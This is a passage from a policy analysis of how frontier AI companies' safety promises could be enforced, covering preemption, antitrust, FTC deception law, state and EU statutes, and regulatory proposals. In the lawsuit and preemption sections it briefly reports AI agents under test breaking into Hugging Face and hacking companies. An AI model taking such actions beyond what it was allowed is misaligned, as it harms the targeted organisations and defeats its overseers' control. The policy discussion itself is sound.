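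CAISI could recommend changes to a model under this plan, but it could not block its release. The company would have to publish what CAISI found and how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She grants that the design avoids giving one government office the power to censor a product, but says it also removes the only way to block a release, and that publishing a warning or suing the company afterward does not undo a catastrophe.

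Eight days later, according to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The two companies agreed that the government should test frontier models but disagreed about whether it should be able to block their release.

A company risks little by publishing a proposal, and what its lobbyists tell Congress about a particular bill would be better evidence of what it wants. Still, these documents make it hard to describe the industry as united behind voluntary promises. Some outside analysts have reached a similar view. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

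### The dispute over preemption

In return for these duties, OpenAI wants the federal law to preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. California, New York and Illinois have developed their own measures on frontier AI. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt their common elements for the whole country and then stop states from regulating the same risks. States could still make rules on subjects such as protecting children and the environment.

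Preemption appeals to companies because they would deal with one set of definitions, audits and reports instead of potentially fifty. OpenAI also says that the three state measures already share common requirements. If so, preemption would save companies only a little trouble today, and much of its value to them may come from preventing stricter state laws later.

Many politicians distrust the idea. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so OpenAI's version is easier to defend. But the state laws have committed supporters. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published by the New York State Assembly in September 2026, describes the recent cases of AI agents hacking companies as "a warning shot to us all". The statement comes from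 the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws.

Khan's main finding is that preemption could come before the things that would have to replace state law. Preemption is simple to enact, and the blueprint specifies it much more fully than those replacements. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Most of the auditors don't exist yet, so OpenAI asks CAISI to certify them and help build the profession. This work could take years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies had to report.

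If Congress passed the easy parts first, it could override working state laws before the federal system was working. OpenAI says that preemption should come once the federal framework is "in place", but a framework can be enacted long before anyone has built the tests. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI had published its methods and certified enough auditors.

### Antitrust law and joint promises

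Companies that want to govern themselves jointly also face a legal obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide by itself to delay a model, but if five rivals agree to delay theirs, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit what customers can buy, even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defense that the ban protected public safety.

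This risk became concrete in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. An agreement may be hard to prove, because competitors can say similar things without agreeing to, and they are generally free to lobby together for a law. But a company's lawyers might still advise it to say less. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, all four companies signed the accord, which commits them to meet regularly and work out standards.

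Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One worry about an exemption is that competitors could use safety talks as cover for agreements on prices or release dates.

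Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information. The Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, which they designed with antitrust law in mind and limited to vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Guidance would help less with a joint pause. In Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma, the most valuable promise is "we will stop if you stop", which is also the promise that antitrust law makes most dangerous for competitors to exchange. A statute requiring each company to stop would largely avoid this problem, so on this point antitrust law strengthens the case for regulation.

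### Lessons from nuclear power and chemicals

Wildeford says that voluntary standards often become law, and cites aviation, where airlines developed safety practices that later shaped federal rules. But Congress also stepped in while commercial flying was still young, and began licensing pilots and aircraft through the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aviation leaders had urged it to act because they thought the business couldn't flourish without federal safety standards.

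Nuclear power is perhaps the best example of successful self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, then grades the plant and shares the result with the heads of the other utilities. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and credited it with making plants considerably safer. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the mid-1990s it had about one. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement was not all due to the institute.

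Rees's title refers to the utilities' belief that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all. That gave them a reason to police one another, but it was not always enough. The institute criticized the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the top executives left.

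In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to accept. The program did not require outside inspections for more than a decade. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal data on toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and found that the members were improving more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied a longer period in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program. One likely explanation is that companies could benefit from the program's reputation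 without following its codes. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

The nuclear institute sent inspectors into the plants, and a regulator could close a plant if the utility ignored them. Responsible Care started without inspectors or that kind of regulatory backing. The White House accord is somewhat better than early Responsible Care because it calls for an outside auditor, but there is no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to penalize a company that ignores its auditor.

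Unlike AI companies, most of the utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. Their self-regulation also came after binding law rather than developing into it. They already needed a federal license to run a reactor when they founded their institute, whereas no American company needs one to release a frontier model.

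## How could the promises be made enforceable?

Policy scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to give someone outside a company the power to enforce its promises. They are easiest to compare when applied to the same promise, that a company will publish its safety test results when it releases a model. Google may have broken this promise. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and tests, although it had promised to report this information publicly. Google called the release experimental, published a card about three weeks later and paid no fine.

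### Suing for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a company's statement is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

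The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer was fooled.

Soon after the White House pledges of July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could already enforce them. Senior people at each company had affirmed the pledges in public, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. Vague wording would not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC considers a statement's overall impression on an ordinary consumer. The article named the promise to report publicly on what models can and can't do as one specific enough to enforce.

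An FTC case over missing test results would be difficult. The 2023 pledge covered only "significant" releases and let companies hold back results that it would be irresponsible to disclose, so a company could argue that the pledge did not require it to publish the results. The FTC would also have to show that the pledge was material, meaning that it mattered to customers. It normally presumes this of express claims and claims about safety, but it developed that presumption for advertising, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of the pledge. A hospital that chose its AI supplier for its safety record would provide stronger evidence.

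The penalty is weak too. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop and then seek about $53,000 for each violation of that order. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have tested this use of Section 5 less often than the number of cases suggests.

A company can avoid most of this risk by openly withdrawing its promise before it releases the model. In 2004, though, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, an educational company that had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. By analogy, an AI company might still owe its customers the results for a model they had already bought, but probably not for the next one.

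The FTC may also choose not to act. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews with its AI writing tool. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws and can use them without the FTC's permission.

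### Holding a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, can be enforced without showing that anyone was misled. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, including the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. The promise is therefore already a legal duty for these companies. To penalize a company for a missing report, the state attorney general would have to show that it released the model without one. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

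Calling a release experimental would probably not exempt it. The law exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, but that hardly describes a model that paying subscribers can use.

SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The company must still publish test results, but only for the assessments its framework calls for, so a company that drops a test may have no result to publish. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover a company's claim to have run a test it had skipped.

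A company that writes its own rules can later rely on ambiguities in them, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

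New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The states differ more on outside checks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that California and New York only require companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, after legislators in both states dropped proposals to make outside evaluation mandatory. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits.

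The European Union's AI Act carries much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show compliance some other way. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including test results. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public might not see the results. A signatory that rewrites its framework must send officials the new version, and the Commission can object if the framework no longer satisfies the Act.

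### Public standards and outside checks

California mostly lets a company decide what its framework contains. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework. The plan covers developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. These developers would have to publish their test results when they release a model.

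Government examiners would then ask whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. They would work much like the Federal Reserve teams that continuously supervise the largest American banks. If a company published nothing, the examiners would only have to show that it had missed a public standard. If it published results from an easy test, they could say that the test was inadequate, which would be much harder for a California prosecutor. ARI wants penalties for noncompliance but doesn't name an amount. It would also let officials halt a model in an emergency, but that power would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

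A company would achieve little by rewriting its promise under this plan, because it could not revise its framework below the federal minimum, and the regulator could not lower the public's margin of safety from one review to the next. The main difficulty is staffing. ARI thinks no healthy market of independent verifiers exists, so the government would have to do all the examinations at first and compete with the companies to hire experts.

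A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop, on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord.

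With 45 days' access, officials could run their own tests and would depend less on what the company chose to report. A company couldn't shorten that period by revising its policy. But the bill would not by itself guarantee that the public saw any results.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. ARI's plan partly meets the concern about judges, since a court would have to approve any emergency order that lasted. Cruz said he was working on his own bill with senators from both parties, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that the bipartisan talks had stalled. Two weeks earlier, *Senate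 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft from Senate negotiators that included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

The effect of a duty of access also depends on what officials may do with what they learn. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Warner introduced in July would have given the National Security Agency access 21 days before release and fined companies that refused at least $100,000 a day. But the agency could respond only with guidance for voluntary changes. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* called this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

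### Private regulators under public supervision

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, doubts that a central government regulator could keep up with AI. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private regulators, each of which would write its own standards and audit its member companies once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but members would get a safe harbour, meaning that people harmed by someone else's misuse of a member's model could not sue the member in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and defective products.

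Ball argues that AI will be a platform technology like the telephone network, and that nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. The liability protection would not cover harm from an AI company's own use of a model, or reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and consumer protection law would still apply.

Suppose a private regulator's standard required companies to publish test results. If a company didn't publish them, the regulator could withdraw the company's safe harbour after finding that it had broken the standard. This penalty would be larger for a company that expected more lawsuits. A company that rewrote its own promise would still be subject to the regulator's standard, but it could leave the scheme or move to another regulator. A company that never joined would have no obligations under the scheme.

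Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body could be stricter, depending on how closely it followed FINRA, the brokerage regulator it is modeled on. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. A developer that withheld its test results could lose the right to release models if Congress copied these rules, but might face no penalty if Congress copied only FINRA's standard-setting role.

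Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, welcomed the idea in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. He wants them to cover how companies treat competitors and customers, as well as technical matters. His precedents come from finance, where the Basel Committee agrees on how much capital banks should hold and national regulators enforce its standards. A standard therefore needs an enforcer, but that can be a different body from the one that wrote it.

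| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | Penalty for a first breach | If the company rewrites the promise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | The FTC | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and it mattered to them | Usually an order to stop | Little remedy for later models |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company didn't publish the required report | Up to $1 million per violation | The duty to report remains, but the company may drop tests |
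| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company broke the Act, intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The Commission can object to the new version |
| ARI's plan | A federal regulator | The company missed a minimum standard | Set by statute, amount not specified | The federal minimum still applies |
| Ball's plan | A licensed private regulator | The company broke the regulator's standard | Loss of the safe harbour | The standard still applies, unless the company leaves |

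### Would companies promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, it has a reason to make fewer promises and word them loosely. For example, a company that now publishes twenty tests might commit to only five. Wang and colleagues asked companies for precise promises that outsiders could verify, but those are also the easiest to sue over.

The best reply is to put the important promises into law, so that companies can't avoid them by staying silent. SB 53 does this for the release report, and ARI's plan would do it for the quality of the tests too. The public also loses little when a company doesn't make a promise it would have broken anyway. But companies keep some promises that they would not have made under threat of a fine, and the public would lose those. Legislators can limit this loss by punishing dishonesty more readily than failure. SB 53, for example, exempts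 statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

### Would private regulators compete by being lenient?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. AI companies that choose their own regulator might likewise switch to a more lenient one.

Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lenient regulator's license, which would remove the safe harbour from every company that regulator had certified. Each company would have a reason to avoid a regulator that was lenient with others. He admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might be reluctant to use it if several large companies, some of them careful, would lose their protection at once.

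ARI's safeguards address the cause more directly. Developers would pay their fees into a government-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. Once private verifiers took over most of the checking, the developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Passing an examination would not protect anyone from a lawsuit. ARI's plan is harder to game than Ball's, but it needs a larger and more expert government staff, which Ball hoped to avoid.

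A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines the two approaches. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes federal minimum requirements for frameworks, annual audits and licensed private verifiers for the very largest developers. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice, who said the audits in an earlier House draft could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

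### How large must a fine be?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $1 million fine with a 50% chance of being imposed therefore deters only breaches worth less than $500,000. If the chance is 10%, the figure drops to $100,000.

Even the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $500,000 fine is roughly nine hours' revenue. A small fine may be enough to make a company publish a routine report, because withholding one gains it very little. But if the results are bad enough to delay an important release, hiding them could be worth many millions, and a $1 million fine would do little to deter the company.

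Daily fines would make long delays more expensive. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a three-week delay like Google's in 2025 could cost up to $21 million. If the company had an even chance of being fined, the expected cost would be up to $10.5 million. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. These are maximum amounts, and a regulator or court might impose much less. Companies also worry about their reputations and customers, so a public finding against them would probably deter them more than the fine alone.

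### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California has sued OpenAI over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation could be true even if OpenAI had kept all its promises. Florida's attorney general has also sued the company. Either state could sue over a broken safety promise under its consumer protection law, which resembles Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act but allows fines for a first deception.

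Private plaintiffs have relied mainly on laws that don't depend on the companies' promises. The chatbot subscribers who brought the antitrust suit complain that the companies are too cautious. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in 2025, chiefly for negligence and a defective product. Their complaint comes closer to testing a promise, because it alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release a model ahead of Google. But they cite the rushed testing as evidence that the product was unsafe, and they don't need to show that OpenAI had promised anything.

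A safety promise can matter in a negligence case. American courts often let a jury hear about a company's own safety rules as evidence of the precautions it considered reasonable, although breaking those rules doesn't by itself prove negligence. A company that promised to publish its test results and then withheld them might therefore have to explain that decision to a jury, even if no regulator acted.
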